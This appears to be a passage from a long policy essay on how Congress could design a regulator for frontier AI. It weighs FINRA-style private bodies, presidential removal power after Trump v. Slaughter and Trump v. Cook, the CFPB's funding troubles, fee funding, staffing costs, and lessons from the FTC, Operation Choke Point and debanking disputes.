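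Several later challenges have stalled on procedural grounds. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims by Alpine and a related firm and held that an appeals court would have to hear their demand for a jury trial. A month earlier, a North Carolina judge had sent another broker's case to an appeals court.

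FINRA's appointments are still being challenged. In a brief filed in a pending appeal, *Kielczewski v. SEC*, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, argues that FINRA's officials enforce federal law and so must be properly appointed government officers, and that a FINRA for AI would be unconstitutional for the same reason. No court has accepted this argument so far, and brokers have worked under FINRA and its predecessor since 1939. But the Supreme Court has become stricter about presidential control of agencies, so a drafter shouldn't dismiss the argument.

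The accounting oversight board avoids most of this problem because the SEC appoints its members. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated the board as part of the government for constitutional purposes and allowed it to keep operating, but ruled that the SEC could remove its members at will.

An AI bill could address the Alpine ruling quite easily by having the private body test models and recommend which ones to block, while a government official issues the orders. In an emergency, the official could sign an order the same day. If the private body could block a release by itself, its first serious decision would probably be challenged in court.

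### The plans for an AI version

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposes a standards body modeled on FINRA. Industry would provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. Benchmarks would determine which models count as frontier models, and the body would update its tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States.

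Microsoft's chief executive quickly supported the idea, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman called it thoughtful. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. Eastland and Cook relied on unnamed sources in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* and could not say who would fund the regulator or which tests it would use.

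By late September the plan had changed considerably. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now intend to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight, according to a report in The Information cited in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A draft executive order that would have provided federal oversight had failed to win enough support within the administration.

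A body like that would take FINRA's name but have very little of its power. Brokers obey FINRA because they can't legally do business with the public otherwise, and because the SEC backs it. Ramzanali and Lenhart add that FINRA enforces nearly a century of federal securities law, while AI has no comparable federal law. The companies could also face antitrust problems if they agreed to slow down together, which Hassabis wants the standards body to be able to arrange. Thomas suggests the President could protect them for now by sponsoring a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act.

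Thomas proposes the most detailed version of a self-regulatory body. Membership would be compulsory, independent board members would outnumber those from industry, and a government supervisor would approve every rule. If the supervisor asked for a rule and the body missed the deadline, the supervisor could write its own. A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, an arrangement similar to the common pool in Gujarat, so no developer could threaten to withhold money.

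He admits that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same advantages, including high pay and faster rulemaking. But he argues that Congress has never done so, while it has set up self-regulatory organizations several times.

*Trump v. Slaughter* added another argument for private bodies by allowing the President to dismiss the heads of nearly every agency. Wilf-Townsend sees outside auditors as a partial buffer because no official could fire their leaders. An auditor that had tested Fable 5 could also have told the public whether Commerce's fears were reasonable.

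Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, starts from the same ruling but rejects the Treasury's plan because it too ultimately relies on an official whom the President can fire. He prefers the model of international accounting standards, which an accountants' club began writing in 1973. The SEC refused to recognize the standards until the club became a board of full-time members with no ties to the firms that funded it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require them. Gadinis wants a similar board to write standards for AI developers, building on their existing safety procedures, and independent auditors to check compliance.

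The weak point is oversight of the auditors. Before Enron collapsed, the United States already had an independent board writing accounting standards, but Enron's auditor approved the company's accounts anyway. Congress then had to add a board to oversee auditors. That board answers to the SEC, whose commissioners now depend on the President. The administration gave the board new leadership in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026).

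A private body can't easily be protected from both presidential control and legal challenge. If it picks its own leaders, as FINRA does, the President can't replace them, but the body is open to the argument about appointments. A body whose leaders are appointed by the SEC is on firmer legal ground but is much less independent.

### Capture and the shortage of assessors

FINRA has thousands of members, so no single firm can easily dominate it, but an AI body might have only six. Thomas expects rivals to keep each other honest, because a strict standard usually burdens some developers more than others, and those it burdens least will want it enforced. They may, but six companies that meet regularly could also agree to go easy on one another, or write rules that suit large developers and keep out small ones. Thomas would have members elect the industry's representatives instead of giving each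 company a seat, which helps less when there are so few voters.

Thomas also wants each developer to name safety officers who sign off on evaluations and hold a license from the private body. Like the members of Boeing's unit, they would still depend on their employer for pay and promotion. But they could lose their license for signing a false report, and they could take it with them to another job. The statute should also let them report pressure directly to the government, and it should punish managers who pressure them.

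*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) proposes that money from outside the industry pay for writing the standards, that companies fund shared testing equipment, and that public-interest institutions carry out the evaluations. Developers would have to commit to funding and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally. At present, evaluators see what the company chooses to show them, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement.

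The shortage of qualified people is harder to fix, and it affects every version of the idea, including the licensed assessors in the FRONTIER Act. Gadinis describes how the evaluator METR had a month with unreleased models at four AI companies at once this spring. It is encouraging that the companies agreed, but one evaluator working with all four also suggests that few organizations can do this work. Suppose only four can test a model for biological risks. If one of them advises the developer and another has just hired two of the developer's engineers, only two are left for random assignment to choose between.

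Delays would hurt small developers most. The newsletter amuseonx points out that a large company can keep an assessor on retainer when assessors are scarce, while a startup may run out of money waiting for an appointment. It suggests publishing waiting times and letting developers transfer valid results from one assessor to another. Allowing transfers would also make it easier to shop around for a lenient assessor, so the agency should have to approve each transfer.

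Nguyen and colleagues warn that an organization with early access to every developer's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Adding assessors would ease the shortage but give spies more places to break into. For the most dangerous tests, such as those on weapons, it would probably be safer to use a few government laboratories and accept longer waits.

The agency also needs enough skilled staff to repeat some of the private assessors' tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the agency could recheck at least one important result for every major model, without telling the assessor beforehand which one. This would take far fewer people than doing all the testing itself, but Congress would still have to let the agency pay its staff enough to stay.

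## Choosing who controls the agency's leaders, money and staff

A President can empty an agency without changing its statute, even if it pays its experts well. He can fire its leaders, stop its funding or dismiss its staff, and since 2025 President Trump has tried all three at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Congress used to limit the firing of agency leaders with a standard formula, which the Supreme Court has now mostly ruled out.

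### The old formula

Congress gave the FTC a leadership structure it had first used for the ICC, with five commissioners on staggered terms, no more than three of them from one party, and removal only for cause. FTC commissioners serve for seven years, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The President appoints them with the Senate's consent and names the chair.

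In January 2025 the FTC had two Republicans and three Democrats. Trump named a Republican chair on his first day in office. The previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as is customary, which left a 2–2 tie. Under the old formula the tie would have lasted until the Senate confirmed a third Republican. The new chair could have stopped Democratic projects but would have needed a Democratic vote to start his own.

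This protection rested on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). William Humphrey was a conservative FTC commissioner who had called the agency a "bureaucracy gone insane". In 1933, two years into Humphrey's term, President Franklin Roosevelt asked him to resign. He refused, and Roosevelt fired him without accusing him of misconduct. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

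The justices ruled unanimously for the estate. Nine years earlier, in *Myers v. United States*, the Court had let a President fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, so the justices had to explain why a commissioner was different. They said the FTC exercised "no part of the executive power" and instead helped Congress by writing reports and the courts by recommending remedies in antitrust cases. That description was strained even in 1935, since the FTC could already bring charges against companies.

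### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He also fired Democrats at agencies that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe products, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which were bound by *Humphrey's*. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three.

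Chief Justice John Roberts started from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to a single President. He reasoned that no President can carry out every law alone, so officials must use the President's power for him, and he can answer for what they do only if he can dismiss them. Roberts found support in the First Congress, which set up the first departments in 1789 with wording that assumed the President could already remove their heads.

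He counted the FTC's rules, in-house hearings and lawsuits in federal court as uses of executive power and stated the test broadly: "When an agency 'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties, it exercises executive power."

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that the Constitution does not mention removal. In her reading, the House in 1789 debated whether the President could remove officials without the Senate's approval, but did not decide whether Congress could require him to have a good reason. She also pointed out that Congress had created dozens of agencies in reliance on *Humphrey's*, and that the rest of the old formula would now be much less effective. A President can defeat a party-balance rule by firing every member from the other party, as President Trump did at the FTC.

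Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with Roberts but worried about the result. Congress gave these agencies enormous powers partly because it thought Presidents would not control them. He wrote that a business that has displeased the White House might survive one agency's investigation, only to face a new rule from a second agency and a prosecution under a third agency's rules. He asked whether Congress would have delegated so much power if it had known that Presidents would control the agencies.

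### The Federal Reserve exception

The Supreme Court treated the Federal Reserve differently on the same day. In August 2025, Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, citing an accusation that she had made false statements on mortgage documents before she joined. No President had fired a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices let her stay in office while her lawsuit continues.

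The law lets the President remove a governor only "for cause". Roberts, again writing for the majority, read this to require a substantial reason that shows unfitness for the job, and wanting a more agreeable replacement did not qualify. Trump had posted on social media that Cook "must resign, now!!!" The majority said she should also have received an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. It did not decide whether Trump could fire her after following these steps.

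Roberts justified the exception on historical grounds. The First Bank of the United States, chartered in 1791, and its successor, chartered in 1816, both influenced monetary policy outside the President's full control, and the Fed continues that tradition. The Fed also has an unusual structure, with privately owned regional banks and a budget that Congress does not set. The government had not disputed that Fed governors may have this protection.

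The exception looks fairly secure, although only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined both majorities. Of the four justices who dissented in *Cook*, only Clarence Thomas said the protection was unconstitutional. The other three, Samuel Alito, Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, mainly objected that the majority had decided too much so early in the case, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why monetary policy should be the only kind of regulation protected from politics.

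### Why an AI agency would probably fall outside it

The longer of the two draft mandates would let a commission write rules for AI developers, order them to delay a model and seek penalties. A commission using these powers would be executing a congressional mandate against private parties, as Roberts defined it, and no eighteenth-century institution did anything similar. Sunstein would prefer an independent commission in principle but doubts that Congress could create one, though he considers it "not impossible".

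Giving the job to the Fed wouldn't help. In a footnote to *Cook*, Roberts wrote that the justices were not suggesting that Congress could give the Fed more powers "attenuated from monetary policy", and testing AI models for biological risks has almost nothing to do with monetary policy.

Roberts left some room for a body that only investigates. He wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and he contrasted the power to sue companies with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Congress could therefore place an AI testing office in the legislative branch, outside the President's control, and have it publish its findings, while a separate executive agency issued orders. The testing office would be harder to defend in court if it could punish a developer that refused access. Congress could also still close it, as it closed its own Office of Technology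 Assessment in 1995 by cutting off its funding.

Some sponsors may still want to try for-cause protection, but they should state in the bill what happens if courts strike it down. Earlier rulings removed the invalid clause and left the agency's powers intact, but Paul, Weiss notes that the majority in *Slaughter* did not decide this point. A developer facing a large penalty could argue that Congress would never have created such a powerful AI commission without making it independent. Sponsors could answer that argument with one sentence in the bill that either keeps all the agency's powers or withdraws a few that Congress would not trust a President to direct.

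### White House review

Trump had begun to bring the independent agencies under his control well before the ruling. On February 18, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14215, which subjected their rules to the White House review that ordinary executive agencies had faced since 1981.

Besides covering rules, the order lets the budget office review independent agencies' spending and set performance standards for their leaders, who must also consult White House staff about priorities. It bars agency employees from presenting, on the government's behalf, legal interpretations that contradict the President or the Attorney General. Trump exempted the Fed's monetary policy but included its supervision of banks, the part of its work that most resembles examining AI developers. The majority in *Cook* upheld the Fed with its existing enforcement powers and did not separate monetary policy from bank supervision,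 so a dispute over supervision may still arise.

There is a good case for some central review of AI rules. A rule about releasing models could affect both military contracts and exports, and an AI agency may not notice every conflict. But the two reviews add months. Congress could limit the budget office's review of AI rules to 30 days and exempt routine updates to the threshold that determines which models are covered. It could also require the office to publish every change it asked for, so readers could distinguish the agency's technical judgment from the President's policy.

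### What happened to the CFPB

Congress tried harder to protect the CFPB than it did almost any other regulator. It created the bureau in 2010, after a financial crisis that began with bad mortgages. Until then, several agencies had shared responsibility for protecting borrowers, and most treated it as a secondary task.

The new bureau had one director, who served a five-year term and could be removed only for cause. Its money came from the Fed rather than from annual votes in Congress. The director could request whatever was "reasonably necessary", up to 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Supporters wanted a regulator that could move quickly and that banks could not weaken by lobbying the committees that write the budget. By early 2025 the bureau said it had obtained more than $21 billion for consumers.

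Opponents attacked both protections from the beginning. In 2011, 44 Republican senators promised to block any director until Congress replaced the post with a board and took control of the budget. They argued that nobody could hold such a director responsible. This complaint was reasonable because a President might serve a whole term without choosing a director.

| Date | Event | What it affected |
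|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | *Seila Law v. CFPB*: a President may fire the director at will | Leader |
| May 2024 | *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association*: the funding is constitutional | Money |
| February 2025 | Trump fires the director; the acting director stops most work and requests no new money | Leader and money |
| April 2025 | The bureau sends dismissal notices to nearly 1,500 of about 1,700 employees | Staff |
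| July 2025 | Congress lowers the funding limit from 12% to 6.5% | Money |
| November 2025 | The Justice Department argues that the Fed has no earnings to share | Money |
| December 2025 | A federal judge rejects that argument | Money |

*Seila Law* began when a law firm refused to hand over documents to the bureau. Five justices held that Congress could not give so much power to a single person whom the President could not dismiss. The Court struck down the director's protection from dismissal but let the bureau keep operating. A five-member commission would probably have survived, because *Humphrey's* still protected commissions in 2020. Congress had chosen a single director partly for speed, and after *Seila Law* a President could redirect the whole bureau by replacing the director.

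The funding held up better in court. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2, in an opinion by Justice Thomas, that an appropriation is valid if Congress identifies a source of public money and its purpose. Congress doesn't have to vote on the funding every year. An AI agency funded by fees should pass the same test.

But the director had to request the money from the Fed. In February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, who also runs the White House budget office, told the Fed that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter because it already held about $712 million. An earlier acting director, Mick Mulvaney, did much the same in 2018. The drafters had guarded against a hostile Congress but had given less thought to a director who did not want the bureau to work.

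In July 2025 Congress cut the most the bureau could draw from the Fed each year from about $823 million to about $446 million, in a budget law that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. In November the Justice Department argued that the Fed could fund the bureau only from its profits. The Fed had been losing money since 2022. After the judge rejected that argument in December, Vought requested $145 million in January 2026.

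The staff lasted longer than the leadership, mainly because Congress had given the bureau specific duties, such as running a complaint system. A judge blocked mass layoffs in March 2025. An appeals court then let the bureau dismiss only employees it had individually found unnecessary for those duties. The bureau sent nearly 1,500 layoff notices within a week, and the judge blocked the layoffs again. In August an appeals panel sided with the government, but in December the full court set that decision aside and agreed to hear the case.

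An AI statute could avoid the weakest clause, which makes funding depend on a request, by requiring the Treasury to transfer a fixed amount every quarter. It could also list duties that a court can check, such as examining every covered developer at least once a year. A President could still appoint someone who does the minimum, but the agency would keep enough staff and money for a later President to revive it.

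### Judgment or responsibility

Roberts would say that the CFPB's troubles are how elections are supposed to work. Voters chose a President who opposed the bureau, and he changed it. In *Slaughter* he argued that agencies independent of the President are still subject to politics because they become more dependent on Congress. He quoted a 2001 academic article by Kagan, who wrote it before she became a judge and who dissented in *Slaughter*. Presidential control also lets people know whom to blame when a regulator fails.

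That argument has some force for AI. A decision to hold back a powerful model could affect a war or the competition with China, and many people would be uneasy if five officials with seven-year terms could make it against the President's wishes. Independence also doesn't guarantee that a regulator will act firmly. The Fed is the most independent regulator in the country, and its supervisors still waited too long to act at Silicon Valley Bank.

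Elections are a blunt way to correct a regulator, however. Voters choose a President for many reasons, and a second-term President won't face them again. Voters may also be unable to see favoritism. Suppose the agency's testers find a serious flaw in a model from a company whose owner has given generously to the President's campaign, and the agency lets the release go ahead. Voters can't judge that decision if nobody publishes the finding. The dissenters in *Slaughter* quoted Senator Daniel Webster's 1835 warning that officials who could lose their jobs at any time would fall into "pliant subserviancy".

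The two concerns apply to different decisions, which a statute can partly separate. It makes sense for a President to influence the general rules, because how much risk the country should accept from AI is a political question, but whether a particular model passed a test is a question of fact. Gadinis concludes that no regulator under the White House can work, but Congress could keep the factual findings away from political staff even if the President controls everything else.

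### What can still slow a President down

Fixed terms no longer guarantee time in office. Roberts noted in *Cook* that for an official whom the President can fire at will, the end of the term is "a ceiling on his time in office, not a floor". Terms that run past a new President's inauguration still have some value, because he has to fire officials publicly to replace them with allies instead of quietly filling empty seats. But this doesn't always stop a President. Trump fired FBI Director James Comey in 2017, before his ten-year term ended.

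The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum (a minimum number of members) for a commission to act, or a larger majority for important votes. If a five-member commission needs four votes and only three members may come from the President's party, someone from the other party has to agree. If the President fires the minority members, at most three members remain, too few for the commission to act.

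That works only against a President who wants the commission to act, because one who wants it to do nothing can fire two people. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 because Trump had fired a member and left it without a quorum. The Federal Election Commission needs four votes from its six members, no more than three of whom may belong to one party, and it has often deadlocked. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can keep an agency from acting quickly, or at all.

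A drafter could require the larger majority only for decisions that reduce safety. An AI commission might need four votes to cancel a testing rule or to approve the release of a model that failed the commission's own tests, but only a simple majority to block a release. An emergency order would need only the chair's signature. Existing safeguards would then stay in place even if commissioners were fired. Developers would object that a bad restriction could become very hard to remove, so each restriction should expire unless the commission renews it.

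Congress could require published reasons as well. The President must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct inside an agency. In January 2025 Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general without doing so. A judge later found that the firings broke the law but did not reinstate them. A requirement to give reasons is easier to enforce for the agency's own decisions, because a court can set aside an order that lacks them. The statute could require the agency to publish its testers' findings alongside its decision on each model, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

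A less familiar tool is an old law that lets bank regulators and the SEC send testimony to Congress without White House approval. An AI bill could copy this provision, so that members of Congress would at least hear the agency's views before the White House budget office edits them.

Career staff have separate legal protection from arbitrary dismissal, but it is less certain than it was. The Congressional Research Service says that *Slaughter* may have implications for civil service protections. Gorsuch said that Presidents can move more positions into a category that lacks protection because its holders influence policy. In early 2026, the administration finished a rule that it estimates would cover about 50,000 positions. Congress could state in the AI statute that employees who test models and examine developers do not make policy. A later President might challenge that, but would have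 to argue against the statute's text.

Sunstein suggests that the President could publicly promise to remove commissioners only for cause. He admits that nobody could enforce the promise but thinks it could still be important. The Senate could ask for it before confirming the first commissioners, and breaking it would be embarrassing. It would not bind the next President, though. In 2010 the Supreme Court wrote that a President may restrain himself but may not reduce his successors' powers. The promise would therefore be most useful in the agency's first few years, while the staff are developing their tests and their reputation.

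### Appropriations or fees

Congress funds most agencies through **appropriations**, usually annual votes that let agencies spend public money. These votes give elected members a regular chance to question an agency and cut wasteful programs, but they also let companies lobby for a smaller regulator each time. If Congress misses the deadline, the agency may have to close. During the shutdown that began in October 2025, the SEC planned to keep fewer than one in ten of its employees at work.

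The OCC stayed open because it gets almost all its money from the banks it supervises and can spend it without a vote in Congress. Twice a year, each national bank pays an assessment based mainly on its size. Banks with poor ratings pay a surcharge of 50% for a rating of 3 and 100% for a 4 or 5. An AI agency could likewise charge more to developers that haven't fixed serious problems it found, since supervising them takes more time.

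The NRC's arrangement falls between the two. The law requires the agency to recover nearly all its costs from reactor owners and applicants, but Congress still decides each year how much the agency may spend. Owners pay a little over $5 million a year for each operating reactor, and the NRC bills applicants about $318 an hour, with a discount for advanced designs. Hourly billing suits an agency that reviews a few large applications, but it would suit AI poorly because developers would pay more whenever an examiner asked another question, giving them a reason to complain about thorough work.

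Fees can make a regulator dependent on the companies it regulates. The Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw savings banks and was funded by their fees. Washington Mutual supplied between 12% and 15% of its revenue, according to a Senate investigation, and the agency was lenient with the bank until it failed in 2008. Some companies had chosen the agency as their regulator because it was lenient. Congress abolished the agency in 2010.

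With six frontier developers, an AI agency would depend on each of them even more. But a developer could not switch to a friendlier regulator if only one existed, and it could not withhold money if the statute fixed the amount. The greater danger is that a large developer might fail or merge with another, suddenly depriving the agency of a sixth or more of its budget. The agency would need permission to keep a reserve, perhaps a year's spending, and to raise the rate for the remaining developers within a limit set by Congress.

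### What the agency would cost

The illustrative budget below uses Hughes's plan for 20 resident officials at each of six developers. The other staff numbers are assumptions. A specialist costs $600,000 a year, including about $400,000 in pay and about $200,000 for benefits, travel and office space.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Resident examiners | 120 people at $600,000 | $72 million |
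| Model testers and security specialists | 130 people at $600,000 | $78 million |
| Lawyers, economists, investigators and support staff | 150 people at $250,000 | $37.5 million |
| Computing power and secure laboratories | Fixed sum | $150 million |
| Private assessors | Fixed sum | $50 million |
| Total | 400 people | $387.5 million |

That is less than half of what the CFPB could draw before Congress cut its limit. If specialists earned $1 million each, with the same extra costs, the total would rise to $612.5 million.

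The revenue figures are uncertain. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) relies on unnamed sources, and OpenAI has not confirmed the figure. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) relies on a single source. Both figures project recent sales over a full year, so actual revenue for 2026 will probably be lower. The table leaves out Google and Meta, which also build frontier models, because their revenue comes mostly from advertising.

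| Revenue of the companies paying | Budget of $387.5 million | Budget of $612.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| $135 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic, unconfirmed) | 0.29% | 0.45% |
| $67.5 billion (half of that) | 0.57% | 0.91% |
| $20 billion (OpenAI alone, 2025) | 1.9% | 3.1% |

The last row is a deliberately harsh test in which one company pays the entire cost. Even then, the fee is about 2% or 3% of revenue, based on the annualized figure that OpenAI's finance chief gave for 2025. If Congress divided the cost equally, it would be much harder on a young developer. Each of six companies would owe about $65 million, which is 6.5% of revenue for one that earns $1 billion. A charge based on AI revenue would be fairer, but a company like Google would have to separate its AI revenue from the rest and would have an incentive to report as little of it as possible.

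### Paying and keeping specialists

None of this works under ordinary federal pay rules, which cap most civil servants' pay at about $200,000. Congress has long let the bank regulators and the SEC set their own pay scales, and an AI statute should let the new agency do the same. But members of Congress may balk at paying an engineer $400,000, the President's salary, let alone $1 million. They could allow the top rates for a limited number of jobs, such as the 250 specialists in the budget above, and keep everyone else on a scale like the SEC's.

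The agency may not have to match the companies' pay. The UK AI Security Institute has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, even though it has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000. Some people will accept less money for early access to every company's models and a say in how the government treats those models. They are less likely to do so if they expect the next administration to dismiss them, so job security and pay partly substitute for each other.

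Hiring from AI companies also creates conflicts of interest. Many recruits hold shares in a former employer, and federal law makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own finances. An engineer from Anthropic or OpenAI may not be able to sell her shares quickly because the company is private. Until she does, she could not examine that company or, in most cases, its closest rivals. With only six developers in the industry, she would have very little to do. Congress could let new recruits hand their shares to an independent trustee who must sell them within a year, and the agency could assign the recruits to research until the sale.

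## Keeping the agency answerable

A regulator with fixed funding and protected staff has a better chance of surviving a hostile President. It can also ignore complaints more easily, so Congress needs ways to correct it without closing it. The failures of older regulators have mostly been overreach, informal coercion and serving the industries they regulate.

**Overreach** means using a power for something Congress never meant it to cover. An early sign is that the agency's usual supporters object, or that its own staff can't say what the limits of a proposed rule would be. **Informal coercion** means pressuring companies through hints and warnings instead of issuing an order they could challenge in court. A sign of this is that companies start dropping a lawful product or customer, but nobody can find a document telling them to. **Service to the industry** begins when officials count the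 industry's growth as their own success. The clearest sign is that they overrule their safety experts to keep a project moving.

### Children's advertising at the FTC

In 1978 the FTC proposed to ban television advertising directed to, or seen by, audiences with a large share of children too young to understand what advertising is for. Companies could still have advertised anything to older children except the sugary foods that posed the greatest risk to teeth. Those advertising other sugary foods to older children would also have had to pay for health messages.

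Beales notes in *Advertising to Kids and the FTC* that three advocacy groups had petitioned for a rule on advertising to children and that the head of the FDA supported them, but the legal basis was weaker. In *The "Kid-Vid" Crusade*, Foote and Mnookin (1980) objected that the FTC relied mainly on "unfairness", a standard with few precedents, when it could have used the better-established ban on deception. The proposal drew more than 60,000 pages of comments. *The Washington Post*, which usually supported the agency, wrote that the FTC would become a "great national nanny".

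Business groups saw a chance to weaken the FTC in the bill that renewed its authority every three years. *The FTC in the 1980's* (Riegel, 1981) calls this bill the agency's "Achilles' heel". Congress let the funding run out, and the FTC closed briefly at the start of May 1980. Newspapers showed its lawyers boxing up the files of open investigations. Later that month, Congress passed a law that barred the FTC from restricting children's advertising on the ground that it was unfair. It also cut the agency's powers over funeral homes, insurance, product standards and brand names that had become ordinary words.

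In 1981 the FTC's staff recommended dropping the proposed ban on advertising to young children. They had concluded that children aged six and under can't judge advertising, but also that the agency couldn't write a workable ban, because the programs and advertisements that appeal to young children appeal to older ones too. The staff could probably have discovered this problem before the agency proposed the rule.

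Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau when he wrote his account, argues that Congress was reacting to a grossly overreaching proposal and not simply to skilled lobbying. That seems fair about the advertising ban. But the same law also gave relief to funeral homes and insurers, which had nothing to do with cereal advertisements. Congress also punished the agency before it had restricted any advertisements under the proposal, and then waited more than a decade to reauthorize the agency.

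Beales adds that the FTC did much better when it went after practices parents couldn't control, such as advertisements that exaggerated what toys could do. An AI agency could use a similar test when choosing its first rules. A parent can see that a child spends too long with a chatbot, but almost nobody outside the developer can tell whether a model would help an attacker.

### Operation Choke Point

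In November 2012, Justice Department lawyers proposed going after fraudulent merchants through the banks and payment processors that handled their money. They called the plan Operation Choke Point and issued 60 subpoenas in 2013, 20 of them to banks supervised by the FDIC. In 2011, the FDIC had already published a list of merchant types it associated with high risk, including payday lenders, gun sellers and tobacco shops, all of which can operate lawfully.

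Members of Congress accused the FDIC of using the list to cut these businesses off from banking. The House Oversight Committee's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC) Involvement in 'Operation Choke Point'* (2014) concluded that the agency had targeted legal industries. The report quoted officials discussing how to make sure bankers saw the list and would "get the message", and accused senior officials of opposing payday lending on personal grounds.

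The FDIC's own Office of Inspector General reached a more mixed conclusion in *The FDIC's Role in Operation Choke Point and Supervisory Approach to Institutions* (2015). It called the FDIC's part in the Justice Department's plan "inconsequential" and found no evidence that officials had used the list to pick banks for scrutiny. Some bankers had nonetheless taken the list as a warning. The FDIC's chairman later called this an agency "failure", according to American Banker's *FDIC still facing heat despite efforts to calm choke point waters*.

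Payday lending was the exception. FDIC officials had discouraged banks from making payday loans since 2003, and the few FDIC-supervised banks that made them had stopped by 2006. Officials then discouraged some banks from processing payments for payday lenders. The inspector general found two written cases, and in both officials mainly cited the risk to the bank's reputation. The inspector general could not determine how often this happened, because the FDIC kept no central record of such letters and the 23 banks in the review were not a statistical sample.

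The inspector general also rejected the charge that officials had acted on personal agendas. It thought they had followed a widely held understanding that the agency's leaders disliked payday lending. That may be worse than personal agendas, because nobody had to give an instruction.

It found the harshest treatment in a dispute over a product that wasn't on the list. Three banks offered loans against customers' expected tax refunds, and the FDIC asked them to stop in late 2009 and early 2010. When they didn't, it sent hundreds of examiners on unannounced visits to 250 tax preparers in 36 states who brokered the loans for one bank. An FDIC lawyer confronted another bank's board. All three banks had given in by April 2012. The agency had drafted a public policy on these loans in 2010 but never finished it.

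The inspector general concluded that the FDIC had the legal authority to do all this, though staff had not always followed written policy. An agency can therefore coerce without exceeding its authority, and a carefully drafted mandate does little to prevent that. The payday lenders could not appeal because the FDIC had issued no order against them. They sued in 2014, and the case was settled in 2019.

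### The later dispute over "debanking"

The argument resumed in August 2025, when President Trump ordered regulators to stop using reputation as a reason to criticize banks, and to identify banks that had refused customers for political reasons. On October 14, 2026, the OCC reported on the nine largest banks it supervises, after reviewing nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of documents.

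According to the National Law Review's *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices* (2026), the OCC found that banks' vague reputation policies had put customers, including firearms, coal and digital asset companies, at a disadvantage because of their views or their lawful business. CBS News' *Top U.S. banks dropped customers over political and religious views, regulator says* reports that banks had also turned away some Democratic-leaning groups. The OCC did not find that any bank had broken the law, and it could not measure how common the practice was.

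The report also does not establish how much of this came from examiners. The OCC blamed pressure from members of Congress, shareholders, activists and local officials. In Business Standard's *Nine large banks engaged in so-called debanking, says US regulator*, JPMorgan, one of the nine banks, blamed years of regulators second-guessing its decisions. Consumer advocates told the same reporters that there was little evidence of a widespread problem. Banks have an interest in blaming their examiners, as the OCC's current leaders do in blaming their predecessors or the banks.

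The OCC and the FDIC had already changed their rules in April 2026 to bar examiners from criticizing a bank because of reputation risk. Mondaq's *FDIC And OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use Of Reputation Risk* (2026) points out that the ban extends to verbal feedback. That closes the gap the FDIC's examiners had used. But officials can also pressure banks to keep customers. The OCC may now weigh a bank's record on debanking when it decides on licenses, so a bank may hesitate to drop a customer even when it has good financial reasons. Lawyers quoted in Mondaq's *OCC releases preliminary findings from debanking investigation* worry that regulators will punish banks for having followed earlier regulatory demands.

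Resident examiners at AI companies would have even more chances to give informal hints. Suppose one remarks that a developer's contract with a gun maker "would be hard to defend". The developer wants a good rating, so it cancels the contract, and the gun maker never learns why. The administration's request that OpenAI stagger the release of GPT-5.6 was also informal, so outsiders had no order to challenge.

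Congress should allow oral warnings, because an examiner who sees a dangerous flaw needs to say so at once. But it could require her to put any request in writing within three working days, cite the legal authority for it, and enter it in a central log. If she didn't, the company could ignore the request without penalty.

### Two agencies that promoted what they policed

The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), had to build nuclear weapons, promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946*, attributes Congress's hurry to develop civilian nuclear power in 1954 largely to fear of falling behind other countries, above all the Soviet Union. One commissioner spoke of a "nuclear power race". Another worried in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the new technology. People now make both arguments about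 AI, with China as the rival.

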